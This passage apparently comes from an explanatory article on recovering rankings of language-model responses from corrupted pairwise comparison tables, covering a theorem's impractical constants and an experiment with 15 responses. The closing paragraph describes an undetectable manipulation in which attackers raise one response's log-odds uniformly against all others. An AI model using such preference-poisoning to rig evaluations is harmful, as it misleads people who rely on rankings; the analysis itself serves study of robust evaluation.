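The constants make the theorem unusable at ordinary sizes. For the four responses of the running example, it requires more than 7 billion answers about each pair to guarantee a perfect order. It also requires the number of corrupted comparisons per response to be less than m/(1024μ²), where μ is at least 1 and measures how unevenly the table's structure is spread over the responses. With 1,024 responses or fewer, the theorem therefore allows no corrupted comparisons.

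A second version first fills in missing comparisons. It needs answers for only about m·log m pairs, but the number of answers it needs per pair grows like m⁴. Its guarantee covers only corruptions whose size shrinks roughly like 1/m.

The experiment was more encouraging than the theory. Nguyen and colleagues collected 15 responses from different language models to a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. They built the table of comparisons from GPT-4 Turbo's ranking of the responses, then deleted about 10% of the comparisons and corrupted about 10% with random numbers. These changes badly distorted the ranking, but their method recovered the correct one. Without corruption, it recovered the table even when half the comparisons were missing.

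But the table came directly from known scores, so the test contained none of the sampling noise that makes real votes hard to clean. The corruption also fell on random pairs, whereas attackers could raise the log-odds of one response by the same amount against every other. The resulting table would have rank 2 and be identical to the one honest readers would produce if they liked that response more, so no method that uses only the table could detect the attack.
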